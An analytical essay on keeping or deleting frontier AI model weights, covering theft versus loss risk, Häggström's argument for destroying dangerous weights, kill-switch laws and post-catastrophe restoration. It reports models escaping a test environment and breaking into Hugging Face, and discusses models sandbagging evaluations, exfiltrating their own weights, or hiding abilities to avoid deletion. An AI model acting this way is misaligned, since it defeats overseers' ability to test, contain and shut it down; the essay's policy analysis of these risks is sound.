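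The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that the risk is small. If ten developers each faced a 9.5 percent yearly risk of theft, there would be a one in 20 chance of no thefts in three years (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a theft. RAND cites a finding that a software flaw found by an attacker stays unknown to outsiders for a median of five years, so a capable state might have copied a model without anyone else knowing.

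### How lasting the harm of a theft is

Nobody can take back weights that a thief has copied. RAND lists only two other things the thief needs to use them, chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weight files. A well-prepared archive makes the weights easier to use, because it includes the code, the tokenizer and instructions for people who don't know the model.

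A developer also cannot supervise how a stolen copy is used. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the company could do this because the model runs on systems it oversees. Anthropic could not have banned anyone from using a stolen copy, and a thief could have removed the model's safeguards.

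The harm from a theft shrinks as the model ages, however, because open-weight models soon catch up. Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. That estimate looks too high for models already on sale, but it could be closer to right for an unreleased model.

The harm also depends on who steals the weights. A thief who posts them on a public website gives the model to criminals everywhere, while an intelligence agency would probably keep it secret and use it against particular targets.

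This suggests that developers should keep more copies of a model as it gets older. A theft would do the most harm while the model is new, and the developer still has the staff and equipment to train it again then. Once public models have overtaken it, extra copies are much safer to keep.

### Whether a lost model can be trained again

After an ordinary fire, a leading developer could repeat the final training run for perhaps $500 million, though competitors would gain ground in the meantime. This would ruin few companies, so the premise is broadly true for a fire.

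Retraining lost weights could be impossible after the disasters that distant backups are meant for. RAND notes that reproducing weights takes the original computing power, the training data and the algorithmic improvements. A war that destroyed a developer's data centres could also cut off new chips, kill or scatter its staff and destroy the data, leaving the developer dependent on a surviving copy.

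The assumption that a developer would retrain a lost model also fails for retired models. Anthropic could probably train something similar to Claude 2, but it has no commercial reason to do so, and engineers may already have replaced the old training code. If every copy disappeared, the loss would in practice be permanent. Stealing Claude 2 would do little harm today, so the argument for keeping few copies is weakest for old models.

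### Whether encryption and storage offline reduce the risk

Encryption weakens the link between the number of copies and the risk of theft. Suppose a developer encrypts its archived copies and splits the key among five people, any three of whom can rebuild it. A thief who steals a tape must then also obtain three shares. If the yearly chance of a tape theft is 0.5 percent at each site and the chance of obtaining three shares is 1 percent, the combined risk from ten tapes is

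1% × (1 − 0.995¹⁰) ≈ 0.05%

This is a tenth of the risk from one unencrypted tape. The calculation assumes the two thefts are independent, but a state that targeted the archive would probably pursue the tapes and the holders of the key shares together. Testing or restoring a copy also requires decrypting it, which temporarily exposes the weights.

A copy that is in service is much easier to attack than one on a shelf. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, as saying that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Researchers have recovered part of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Nobody can query a tape on a shelf or reach it over a network. RAND recommends that developers at SL5 keep weights on a completely isolated network except when they need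 them to serve users.

A courier or guard can steal an offline copy. Someone could also copy a tape and put it back, which may leave no trace unless the archive uses tamper-evident bags and checks them.

A popular model already exists in many copies. A service running a 1 TB model on 4,000 chips, with eight chips per copy, has 500 copies in memory. One intruder might reach them all through the same network, so they are not 500 separate risks, but one sealed tape still adds little risk by comparison. A developer worried about theft would usually gain more by protecting its servers than by giving up its last offline backup.

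### A worked example with invented numbers

The total-loss formula given earlier can be set against a similar formula for theft. Let q be the yearly chance that a thief steals any one copy. If thefts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies is stolen is

T = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This example uses the earlier values of p = 1 percent for the separate loss of each copy and c = 0.1 percent for an event that destroys them all, along with q = 0.5 percent. All three numbers are invented, because nobody has published real rates.

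An extra copy is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it risks:

(fall in chance of loss) × (harm of loss) > (rise in chance of theft) × (harm of theft)

Dividing the increase in the chance of theft by the decrease in the chance of loss gives a break-even ratio, which is how bad a loss must be, compared with a theft, for an extra copy to be worthwhile. A second copy raises the chance of theft by 0.4975 percentage points and lowers the chance of loss by 0.989 points, so the ratio is 0.4975 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 0.5. The second copy is therefore worthwhile if a loss would be more than about half as bad as a theft.

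| Copies | Yearly chance of loss | Yearly chance of theft | Break-even ratio for the newest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.099% | 0.500% | – |
| 2 | 0.110% | 0.998% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1001% | 1.493% | 50 |
| 4 | 0.1000% | 1.985% | About 5,000 |

A second copy is therefore worthwhile if losing the model would be at least about half as bad as having it stolen. A third is worthwhile only if loss would be at least about 50 times as bad as theft. If a loss costs $600 million and a theft costs $1 billion, the second copy saves about $5.9 million a year on average by preventing loss, but adds about $5 million a year in expected theft costs. The third saves about $59,000 a year and adds another $5 million.

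These results assume that the third copy is exposed to the same disasters as the others. If the common event cannot reach it, the chance of loss falls from 0.110 percent to 0.0011 percent, and the ratio falls from 50 to about 4.5. If it is also sealed offline and only a tenth as likely to be stolen, the ratio falls to about 0.45. The case for a third copy therefore depends far more on where the developer puts it and how well it is sealed than on the number of copies.

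The cost of a loss also depends on its cause. If the common event were a war that made retraining impossible, so that losing the model cost $10 billion, the distant copy would save about $9.9 million a year in that case alone. That is roughly twice the added theft risk, even without sealing.

### What the example leaves out

The theft rate, q, matters most and is the least certain number. If q were 5 percent, a second copy would be worthwhile only if losing the weights were nearly five times as bad as having them stolen.

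Thefts are also unlikely to be independent. An intruder who takes over an account that manages three copies needs to steal only one, so the second and third copies add less theft risk than the formula gives. They also add less protection against deletion, because the same intruder could delete all three.

With these numbers, the chance of at least one theft in 30 years is 14 percent for one copy and 36 percent for three. These figures exaggerate the harm, however, because the model would be obsolete for most of those years.

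The formula does not distinguish the developer's losses from other people's. The developer bears the loss of a model, but if criminals use a stolen one, much of the harm falls on others. A company that counted only its own losses might keep too many poorly protected copies. It might also keep too few distant ones, because a surviving model could be useful to a whole society after a catastrophe, and the company would not be paid for that.

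### Häggström's case for destroying some weights

In the worked example, a surviving copy is always good for its owner. In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk, disputes this for the most dangerous models. He criticizes Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its released models.

Häggström argues that tests before release are unreliable, partly because a capable model might deliberately perform badly. Users and researchers have often found new abilities in a model months after its release. He imagines Anthropic discovering that a model already in service is extremely good at building biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. The company would have to shut it down at once. If Anthropic kept the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related AI could copy them out. He thinks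 keeping them could be unacceptably reckless. Since he considers the situation plausible, he concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

An AI copying weights out is less speculative now than when he wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. They were pursuing a test objective, not trying to copy themselves, but models that can do this might also be able to reach poorly protected weights on a network.

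### Replies to Häggström

A commenter on Häggström's essay suggested moving a dangerous model to an offline, high-security facility, where researchers could study why it behaved as it did. The model's owner would permanently delete it on a fixed date. Häggström has accepted that sealed storage might make sense in some circumstances, but he still worries that a promise made in advance would distort the decision.

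Smallpox is the obvious comparison. In 1978, a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the virus and died. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and since the 1980s only two, in the United States and Russia, have officially held the virus. Governments have repeatedly postponed destroying these last stocks, partly so that scientists can keep studying them. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, six of which contained the virus. A developer could likewise overlook a copy of a dangerous model, and files are far easier to duplicate than vials.

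Someone has to enforce an expiry date. If the archive's key is split among five people and any three can rebuild it, at least three of them must destroy their shares, because destroying only two would leave three working ones. In general, if any k of n shares can rebuild the key, the holders must destroy at least n − k + 1. They would also have to be certain that nobody had made a spare copy.

Anthropic, however, argues that keeping weights can help safety, because models may behave worse if retirement means deletion. A rule of deleting any model found to be dangerous could give a model that valued its survival a reason to hide dangerous abilities. Häggström rejects this reasoning, arguing that if people have to choose their policies so as not to provoke an AI, they should never have built it. His objection is persuasive about what developers should build, but it offers little help to a company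 that already has such a model.

He takes Anthropic's concern for the models' welfare more seriously and thinks some precaution is reasonable, given how little anyone knows about whether AI can have experiences. An offline copy would satisfy that concern as well as a running one would, at least if deletion is what causes the harm.

Destruction may also achieve less than Häggström's scenario suggests. A developer that deletes the weights but keeps its code, data and chips can train a similar model, and so can a thief who steals the training recipe. Competitors may reach the same ability within months. Deletion therefore mainly delays the danger, and it is most valuable while no other model has the dangerous ability. The model would also be most useful to researchers in that period, because they could use it to prepare defences before others caught up.

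Whether to keep or delete the model depends on how well the developer can seal the copy. If the only copy is on an encrypted tape with a split key, keeping it for a year of study looks reasonable. If copies are spread across partners' servers and staff machines, deleting every copy the company can reach is safer. Anthropic has since added an exception for extreme cases to its promise, which partly answers Häggström, but it does not appear to have published a procedure for deciding which cases qualify.

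### How backups complicate shutdown and recall

Shutting down a model normally means stopping the programs that run it. The weights stay in storage, and the developer can start the model again within hours. Many online services also have software that starts a replacement at another site when one site stops responding. Unless engineers switch this software off first, it could automatically restart a model that was shut down deliberately.

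Deletion is harder, because the measures that protect a model from loss also protect it from its owner:

| Protection against loss | Difficulty when the developer wants to delete the model |
|---|---|
| Copies on several continents | Staff must reach every site or destroy the key to every copy |
| Storage that forbids changes | The files may have to stay until a lock expires |
| Offline tape or film | No remote command can erase it |
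| Copies in other organisations' hands | Each holder must cooperate |
| Several copies of the key | Staff must find and destroy them all |

OpenAI cannot reach the copy of o3 at Los Alamos National Laboratory through a network, and the laboratory would have to agree to erase it.

Backups can also make a shutdown easier to accept. A hospital that relies on a faulty model can go back to the previous version if the developer still has it. Officials may hesitate to order a shutdown if customers would have nothing to use instead.

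A developer can recall every copy of a model only if it knows who has them. It can ask each of ten partners to confirm deletion, but it can't do this for an open-weight model, which people run on their own hardware.

### What cryptographic erasure can prove

Destroying the encryption key is the quickest way to delete an archive that is spread around the world. Suppose a developer has encrypted tapes in Ireland and New Zealand, and the only copies of the key are in two hardware security modules in California. Staff can make the tapes unreadable within minutes by ordering both modules to erase the key. The same method works for encrypted film.

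The developer can produce fairly good evidence that it erased a key. Two witnesses can watch, and some hardware security modules can sign a record stating that they created the key, never allowed anyone to export it and then erased it. An auditor who trusts the module's maker can check the signature. This shows that those modules no longer hold that key.

Destroying the key does not prove that the model is gone. Every running copy was decrypted on some machine, where someone with access could have saved it. Training checkpoints, compressed versions and copies held by cloud partners may have had different keys or none. NIST's guidance on wiping storage devices warns against relying on key destruction if the data were on the device before encryption began, because readable fragments may remain. If somebody kept a copy of the key, the tapes can still be read.

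An auditor can also test a particular machine by filling its entire memory with random data and asking it to return a checksum that it could compute only if it had stored all of that data, which would leave no room for the weights. But an auditor can test only the machines it knows about, and no test can prove that a copy does not exist somewhere else. The auditor can therefore confirm only that the developer destroyed every copy on its list. This makes a complete register of copies, like the one in the EU's code of practice, as important to deletion as the erasing itself.

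### How laws define shutdown

Lawmakers have usually defined shutdown as stopping a model from running, without requiring anyone to destroy it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that it remains dangerously unclear what the proposed "kill switches" would turn off.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as ending the training and operation of covered models and their derivatives under the developer's control. This left out copies that other people controlled, such as downloaded ones. An analysis of the July 2024 version by the law firm Orrick (2024) lists modification, shutdown and deletion as separate orders that officials could seek in special cases, which implies that shutdown alone did not include deletion. The governor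 vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. They would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users and "shut down" the technology, a phrase the bill does not define. The Department of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident, such as a model concealing its actions from monitors or causing ten deaths. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

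Under the same bill, a company that received such an order would have to preserve the model's weights. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, explains that the weights would help investigators find out what happened. This is close to the opposite of Häggström's proposal, since companies would have to keep exactly the models that had proved most dangerous. The bill sets no time limit on this duty and no standard for storing the weights securely. A secure offline copy with an expiry date would meet some of both sides' concerns. The bill also lists moving customers to an earlier version as a possible response, which would work only if the company had kept one.

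| Measure | Status | What has to stop | What happens to stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Training and operation under the developer's control | Deletion was a separate order |
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | Proposed in 2026 | Answering requests and user access; "shut down" undefined | The company must preserve them |
| Export-control order to Anthropic | In force for 18 days in June 2026 | Access by foreign nationals | Anthropic kept them |
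| AI Act, European Union | In force | Sale or use, if the Commission requests withdrawal or recall | The definition of recall does not mention destroying them |

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the only real shutdown in the table. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes its effect as a global kill switch, although the weight files were untouched. He notes that export controls fit weights more naturally than remote use of a running model. A rule limited to weights would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive the files. But it could bar employees who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents from handling them, including researchers trying to fix the problem that led to the order. It could also bar these employees from holding a share of a backup's key.

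## Restoring a model after a large-scale catastrophe

A backup that has been neither lost nor stolen is useful only if somebody can run it. Restoring a model means getting it to run again and checking that it behaves as before. This takes much more than the weights, and several of the other things needed wear out or go out of date long before tape or film does. The lifetimes in the table are rough engineering estimates.

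| What a restorer needs | How long it lasts | How to archive or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture description | Centuries on good paper or film | Print it; engineers could guess parts of it from the labels in the weight file |
| Tokenizer | The same | Print it or store it with the weights; very hard to reconstruct |
| Inference code | A few years before changes in other software break it | Store the source and exact versions of everything it uses, plus a short, plain version |
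| Drivers and operating system | Eight to ten years of updates, longer on a machine nobody changes | Store the installers, and a computer on which they already work |
| Compatible AI chips | Six to ten years of heavy use, perhaps more | Store spares, or run the model on ordinary processors |
| About 1 TB of memory | Ten years or more | Salvage it from other servers |
| Electricity | Days on a generator's fuel; 25 years or more for solar panels, 10 to 15 for their batteries | Solar panels or a small hydroelectric plant |
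| Cooling | Months, if a liquid system gets no maintenance | Slower machines that need only fans |
| Decryption keys | As long as enough holders survive and can meet | Extra shares in other regions |
| People who know how | A few years after the team breaks up | Written instructions that outsiders have tried |
| Tests with recorded answers | Centuries on good paper or film | Irreplaceable once the last working copy has gone |

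### Keeping the software usable

Software can stop working within months. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 with code for the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning toolkit. Google released the second version that September without a component the code needed, so the original program would not run on an up-to-date installation. GPT-2 is still easy to use because outsiders rewrote the code for other toolkits and converted the weights. Outsiders could not do this for a closed model.

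An archivist can store the exact version of every program the model needs, but those programs also depend on an operating system and a particular chip. NVIDIA's 580 driver series of 2025, for example, was the last to support chips introduced in 2017. A short program with no dependencies is safer. The programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote one that runs Meta's Llama 2 models in about 700 lines of C, a language that has been in use for 50 years. It would fit on about 14 printed pages. A trillion-parameter model would need a longer program, and a plain version would run slowly, but engineers could check a faster one against its answers.

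Only some recent chips can run Kimi K3's four-bit format directly, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI hardware. NVIDIA's older H100 and H200 can load the file but have to convert the numbers during computation.

Volunteers have begun to build tools for saving and restoring models, such as darsay, a free program that saves open-weight models with checksums, licences and a record of where each file came from. It can run supported models offline, but it prepares the software for each model on its first run, so anyone preparing for a disaster should do that run in advance. The project publishes its file layout, so people can recover an archive without the tool.

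A commercial service includes more than a model. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Todd Thiemann lists prompts, configuration data and the documents a model searches among the things a business may have to recover. A developer's list would also include its standing instructions to the model and the classifiers that screen requests. If engineers restored Claude Fable 5 without its classifiers, the model would work but have weaker safeguards than the public version.

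### Memory and speed

To produce one token, a computer has to read every weight it uses from memory and multiply it by something. Modern chips multiply much faster than memory can supply the numbers, so reading usually sets the limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A server that can read 500 GB a second takes two seconds to read the 1 TB model. If the model uses every weight for every token, the server produces at most 0.5 tokens a second, and a 500-token answer (about 375 words) takes at least 17 minutes.

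Most large open-weight models, including Kimi K3, avoid this with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a few of the model's experts for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, has one trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, according to Local AI Master. At one byte per parameter, the server reads 32 GB per token and can produce almost 16 tokens a second, so the same answer takes about half a minute. The server still needs access to all 1 TB, because the next token may use different experts.

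In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K2, an earlier trillion-parameter model, without any data-centre AI chips. Their machine had two ordinary server processors, 1.15 TB of standard memory and two gaming graphics cards. It generated 22.4 tokens a second, faster than most people read. They put the price of standard memory at about $3 per gigabyte, compared with $30 for the faster kind in AI chips. At those prices, 1.15 TB costs about $3,500 in standard memory and about $35,000 in the faster kind.

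Someone restoring a model without enough memory to hold it can leave most of the weights on a drive and read them as needed. Suram (2026), in *Cacheable by Design?*, ran a 134 GB model this way on a gaming PC with 40 GB of memory in total. The PC read about 12 GB per token from a drive that supplied 2.4 GB a second. It generated 0.13 tokens a second from a cold start and 0.44 once part of the model was in memory. On that drive, the 1 TB example would take about 13 seconds per token and nearly two hours per answer.

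| Machine and model | Bandwidth | Read per token | Most tokens per second | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example server, all 1 TB used | 500 GB/s | 1,000 GB | 0.5 | – |
| Example server, 1 TB mixture of experts | 500 GB/s | 32 GB | 16 | – |
| Example server, Kimi K3 | 500 GB/s | 52 GB | 10 | – |
| Wang and colleagues' server, Kimi K2 | 1,228 GB/s | 32 GB | 38 | 22.4 |
| Suram's gaming PC, 134 GB model | 2.4 GB/s | 12 GB | 0.2 | 0.13 to 0.44 |
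| Laptop, 3.5 GB model | 50 GB/s | 3.5 GB | 14 | – |

The Kimi K3 row is based on the 104 billion active parameters listed on the model's Hugging Face page, at half a byte each. K3 would also need more memory than Wang and colleagues' machine has, about 1.56 TB according to Thunder Compute. The laptop figures come from *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a paper on running models on ordinary processors.

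Future machines might keep the weights in fast flash chips, which hold data without power. *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box* (Xia, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a single machine that would hold a trillion-parameter model this way. With six flash packages, it could read about 2,300 GB a second. Such a machine, which exists so far only as a design study, could stay switched off for months and then start without fetching the weights from elsewhere.

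### Checking that the model behaves as before

Checksums can show that the files are intact, but not that the code around them is correct. A wrong tokenizer or a misplaced layer could make intact weights produce nonsense or, worse, text that seems fine but contains more mistakes than it should.

The most sensitive test compares the probabilities the restored model gives to each possible next token with those recorded from the original. Suppose the archive records that, after "Water boils at 100 degrees", the original gave "Celsius" a probability of 0.91. A restored copy that gives 0.909 is probably sound, since different chips round numbers slightly differently, but if it gives 0.6, something is wrong. A few hundred such prompts, with the highest probabilities for each, would fit on a few dozen printed pages.

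Comparing whole answers word for word is a poor test of whether a restored model matches the original. A rounding difference can change one token, which changes the rest of the answer. Many services also pick tokens partly at random, so even the original may give different answers to the same prompt.

Restorers can use benchmark scores to check whether a model is roughly as capable as it was, but the scores are not much help in finding the cause of a small difference. When Wang and colleagues compared their setup with the official results, their Kimi K2 scored 80.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against an official 81.1. The other three comparisons fell short by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues think small mismatches in settings are the likely cause. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so random variation would typically shift the score by less than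 0.4 points and probably does not explain the 1.1-point gap. If a stored model came back with the same gap after 30 years, nobody could tell from the score whether a setting was wrong or some weights were damaged.

An archivist should record the test settings as well as the answers. The tests should also include requests that the original model refused, because a restored model could match the old scores on general knowledge and still have lost its safeguards.

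### Old programs that people have revived

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, is probably the best example of a restoration from archives. In 2021, researchers found a printout of its original code among his papers. In December 2024, they got the program running on software that imitates the IBM 7094, a computer of that period, under a reconstructed version of its operating system. They had to write a few missing functions. The restored program almost exactly reproduced a conversation that Weizenbaum had published in 1966.

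Reviving ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, depended on a paper printout of its code, an emulator of the original computer, and a recorded conversation to check the output against. A frontier model's archive could include equivalents of all three. But ELIZA was tiny, and a modern laptop can easily emulate a 1960s computer. Emulating today's AI chips on ordinary processors would be very slow, so rewriting the model's code to run directly on those processors is more promising.

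Rebuilding a network from its description can work too, but the result is a different network. In 2022, Karpathy used the published paper to rebuild a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. The original training images were not available, so he trained new weights on similar images. His version made somewhat fewer mistakes than the original.

No leading developer appears to have publicly described a drill in which staff took a frontier model out of long-term storage, rebuilt the software around it and compared its answers with old ones. The closest public example is from August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. GPT-4o had remained available through OpenAI's API, so the company did not need to retrieve it from an archive. Companies may well run private drills, and they regularly return to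 a previous version when a new one has problems.

### Four catastrophes

| What has failed | What could run, and on what | For how long | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | The same model on chips at other sites | Indefinitely | Spare chips; a key kept only at the lost site |
| A whole region | The same model on another continent | Indefinitely | Capacity, communications, legal permission |
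| Chip production worldwide | Existing models on existing chips | Probably decades, for fewer and fewer users | Worn-out parts |
| Industry and power grids | Small models on laptops; perhaps a large one on a single server | Five to twenty years | Electricity, then batteries and spare parts |

### One data centre lost

Moving and decrypting 1 TB of weights takes less than an hour on a good connection, so a developer that loses one site can have its model running elsewhere the same day if chips are available. A company with five equal sites can lose one without turning users away only if it was using no more than 80 percent of its chips. Ordinary breakdowns already use up some of the spare chips. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 NVIDIA chips at the University of Illinois over 855 days. They estimated that a large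 system would need 5 to 20 percent extra machines to cover breakdowns.

On 23 September 2026, Russian forces damaged a data centre in Kyiv that the hosting company ITLDC used. ITLDC's *UA2.IEV* describes how the company restored customers' virtual servers in other countries from backups kept on separate systems. About 70 percent of the servers on its newest drives were back after two days, and the whole current platform was running after five. Older systems needed different procedures. A model is simpler to restore than ordinary servers in one way, because one set of files serves every customer. But a developer's older models might well cause similar trouble, since engineers keep the newest software in the best order.

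The largest AI sites are hard to replace. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) estimates that the Indiana site Amazon built for Anthropic has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts. If a fire destroyed the site, Claude would still run, but probably for fewer people or with lower usage limits.

### A region lost

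After the strikes in the Gulf, AWS customers with copies elsewhere resumed work long before anyone repaired the buildings. The Times of Israel reported that AWS told customers it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, about a year after the first strike there. That wait would matter little for a finished model if a copy and enough chips were available on another continent.

Users in the damaged region could keep using the model remotely. An answer generated at 22 tokens a second needs only about 90 bytes a second, so a satellite link of 1 megabit a second could carry more than 1,000 answers at once in principle, and several hundred in practice. The round-trip delay over 6,000 km of cable, about 60 milliseconds, would be barely noticeable in conversation. If war cut every link, people in the region would need a local copy, and an open-weight model on a machine like Wang and colleagues'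 would be a reasonable choice.

The outlook is worse for a company whose chips are all in the region. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* reports that the sites housed three supercomputers with NVIDIA A100 chips, which Yandex will find hard to replace because sales to Russia are restricted. Even if Yandex had all its models backed up on tape, it might not have the hardware to run them all.

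American developers have much of their computing in one country, so a war that reached North America would put them in a similar position. Their partners abroad hold some running copies, but the people authorized to open a sealed archive might be dead or out of contact, and export rules might forbid the foreign staff from handling the weights. A written plan that names a successor on another continent would help if the government had approved it beforehand.

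### Chip production stopped worldwide

Advanced chips come from very few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, argues that governments could halt production because there are only a handful of suitable factories, packaging plants, memory makers and suppliers of the most advanced lithography machines. A war over Taiwan or a severe pandemic might also halt production, without anyone intending it.

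Restarting chip production would be slow. Making a chip can take over 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Factories also need spare parts, service engineers and constant adjustment. If only one supplier makes a chemical pure enough, losing that supplier can stop a production line, even if the chemical is cheap.

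Existing chips would keep working, and for longer than people often assume. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years, but that largely reflects how quickly owners replace them. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power earns more by swapping old chips for new ones that do more work per watt. If nobody could buy new chips, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running.

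In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the popular three-year figure for GPU lifespan to an anonymous interview. Against it, he cites Google's claim to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use and the head of AWS, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in making their chips seem durable. The best independent data come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran for nearly seven years with 18,688 NVIDIA chips. According to Goedecke, more than 95 percent of the chips in the best-cooled cages survived three years. After six years, about 60 to 90 percent had survived, depending on how close they were to the cold air.

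Those six-year rates correspond to losing roughly 2 to 8 percent of the chips each year. The table applies them, along with a much worse rate, to the service described earlier, which ran 500 copies of a 1 TB model on 4,000 chips.

| Chips failing each year | Left after 10 years | Left after 25 years | Copies that could still run after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,270 | 2,410 | About 300 |
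| 8% | 1,740 | 500 | About 60 |
| 20% | 430 | 15 | 1 |

Even if 20 percent of the chips failed each year, engineers could still run one copy of the model after 25 years by moving the working chips into the same few machines. The number of people the model could serve would shrink long before it stopped running.

Assuming a steady failure rate is optimistic, however, because parts age together. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* explains that Titan's chips began failing in 2016, four years after the machine started work, when silver sulfide corroded a resistor on their circuit boards. Because chips of the same product can share a weakness like this, the operators of a surviving fleet would be safer with chips from several makers. They could also run the chips cooler and for fewer hours, since heat and heavy use were both associated with more failures in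 the Titan study. Many faults do not destroy a chip, though. Cui and colleagues describe one that took a machine out of service for 23 hours until a restart fixed it.

Fans, pumps, power supplies and drives would also wear out, and most contain chips themselves. Engineers would have to take parts from idle machines. Data centres could also run older or slower equipment, including ordinary processors, which are far more common than AI chips.

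The ability to train new frontier models would decline faster than the ability to run old ones. If a fleet of 100,000 chips lost 8 percent a year, about 43,000 would remain after ten years, and the hypothetical $500 million run would take roughly seven months instead of three. Copies of the best existing weights would become more valuable each year because they would be harder to replace.

### Industry and power grids collapsed

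In the worst case, a nuclear war or comparable disaster would end large-scale manufacturing and shut down the grid. Most data centres have enough generator fuel for a few days. After that, the most advanced machines would be the least useful because they need so much power and cooling. According to Help Net Security, racks of AI chips draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and those above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling.

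A laptop needs far less. Suppose a 100-watt solar panel gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day, and a quarter of the energy is lost in the battery and wiring. The panel then supplies 300 watt-hours a day, enough to run a 40-watt laptop for seven and a half hours. Running a 3.5 GB model at its maximum speed of 14 tokens a second, the laptop could write about 750 answers a day.

Running a single large server on solar power is harder but possible. A machine like Wang and colleagues' might draw 2 kilowatts at full load. Running it for eight hours a day would take 14 solar panels of 400 watts, about as many as on a house roof. At 22 tokens a second, it could write almost 1,300 answers a day, enough for a small town. A standard server with eight data-centre chips draws about 10 kilowatts and would need nearly 70 panels for the same hours.

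| | Laptop with a small model | Server with the 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 100 watts | 5,600 watts |
| 500-token answers a day | Up to 750 | Almost 1,300 |
| Memory used | 3.5 GB | About 1 TB |
| Who could set it up | Anyone with the files | A skilled engineer, preferably before the disaster |

The server would give much better answers, but someone would need to have already stored the complete weights on a drive beside it. A downloaded copy of Kimi K3 would work, but a closed model's weights would probably be in a vault on another continent, with the key shared among people who couldn't travel to meet.

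Either machine would fail eventually. Laptop batteries lose capacity within a few years, though with the right adapter the solar panels could run most laptops directly during the day. A reasonable guess is that one machine would last ten years, and a group with spares might keep one running for twenty. After that, the weights would be unreadable until somebody could build computers again.

### What a model would be worth to survivors

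The best-known plan of this kind is partly a joke. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison told *MIT Technology Review* that he kept some favourite open-weight models on a USB stick. He called them a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia" and said he could "help reboot society with the help of my little USB stick" (Willison, 2025). He later said on Hacker News that this was a throwaway remark, but that he did think Mistral Small 3.2 on a solar-powered laptop would be useful after a collapse.

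Unlike a book, a model can help someone who does not know the word "cholera" but can describe the symptoms in their own language. It can suit its explanation to what they already understand and then answer questions about what to do with the materials they have.

But a model small enough to fit on an old phone "hallucinates constantly", according to the magazine's reporter. A larger model would do better, but even a modest error rate is dangerous in practical work. If a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole procedure right about 60 percent of the time. A survivor treating water with bleach might not notice that the model's dose was ten times too strong.

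An offline encyclopedia has less of this problem, since people wrote and checked it. Willison's post cites a comparison by the programmer Evan Hahn, who found that the text of the English Wikipedia takes up 13.8 GB, about as much as Mistral Small 3.2 at 15 GB. Both fit easily on one USB stick, and Willison agreed with commenters that anyone making one should include Wikipedia.

A model and an encyclopedia work better together. A program can search the encyclopedia for passages relevant to a question and give them to the model, which answers from them and names the articles so the reader can check details, such as a dose, in the original text. This makes a tiny model much more useful, because it has to understand a page instead of remembering it.

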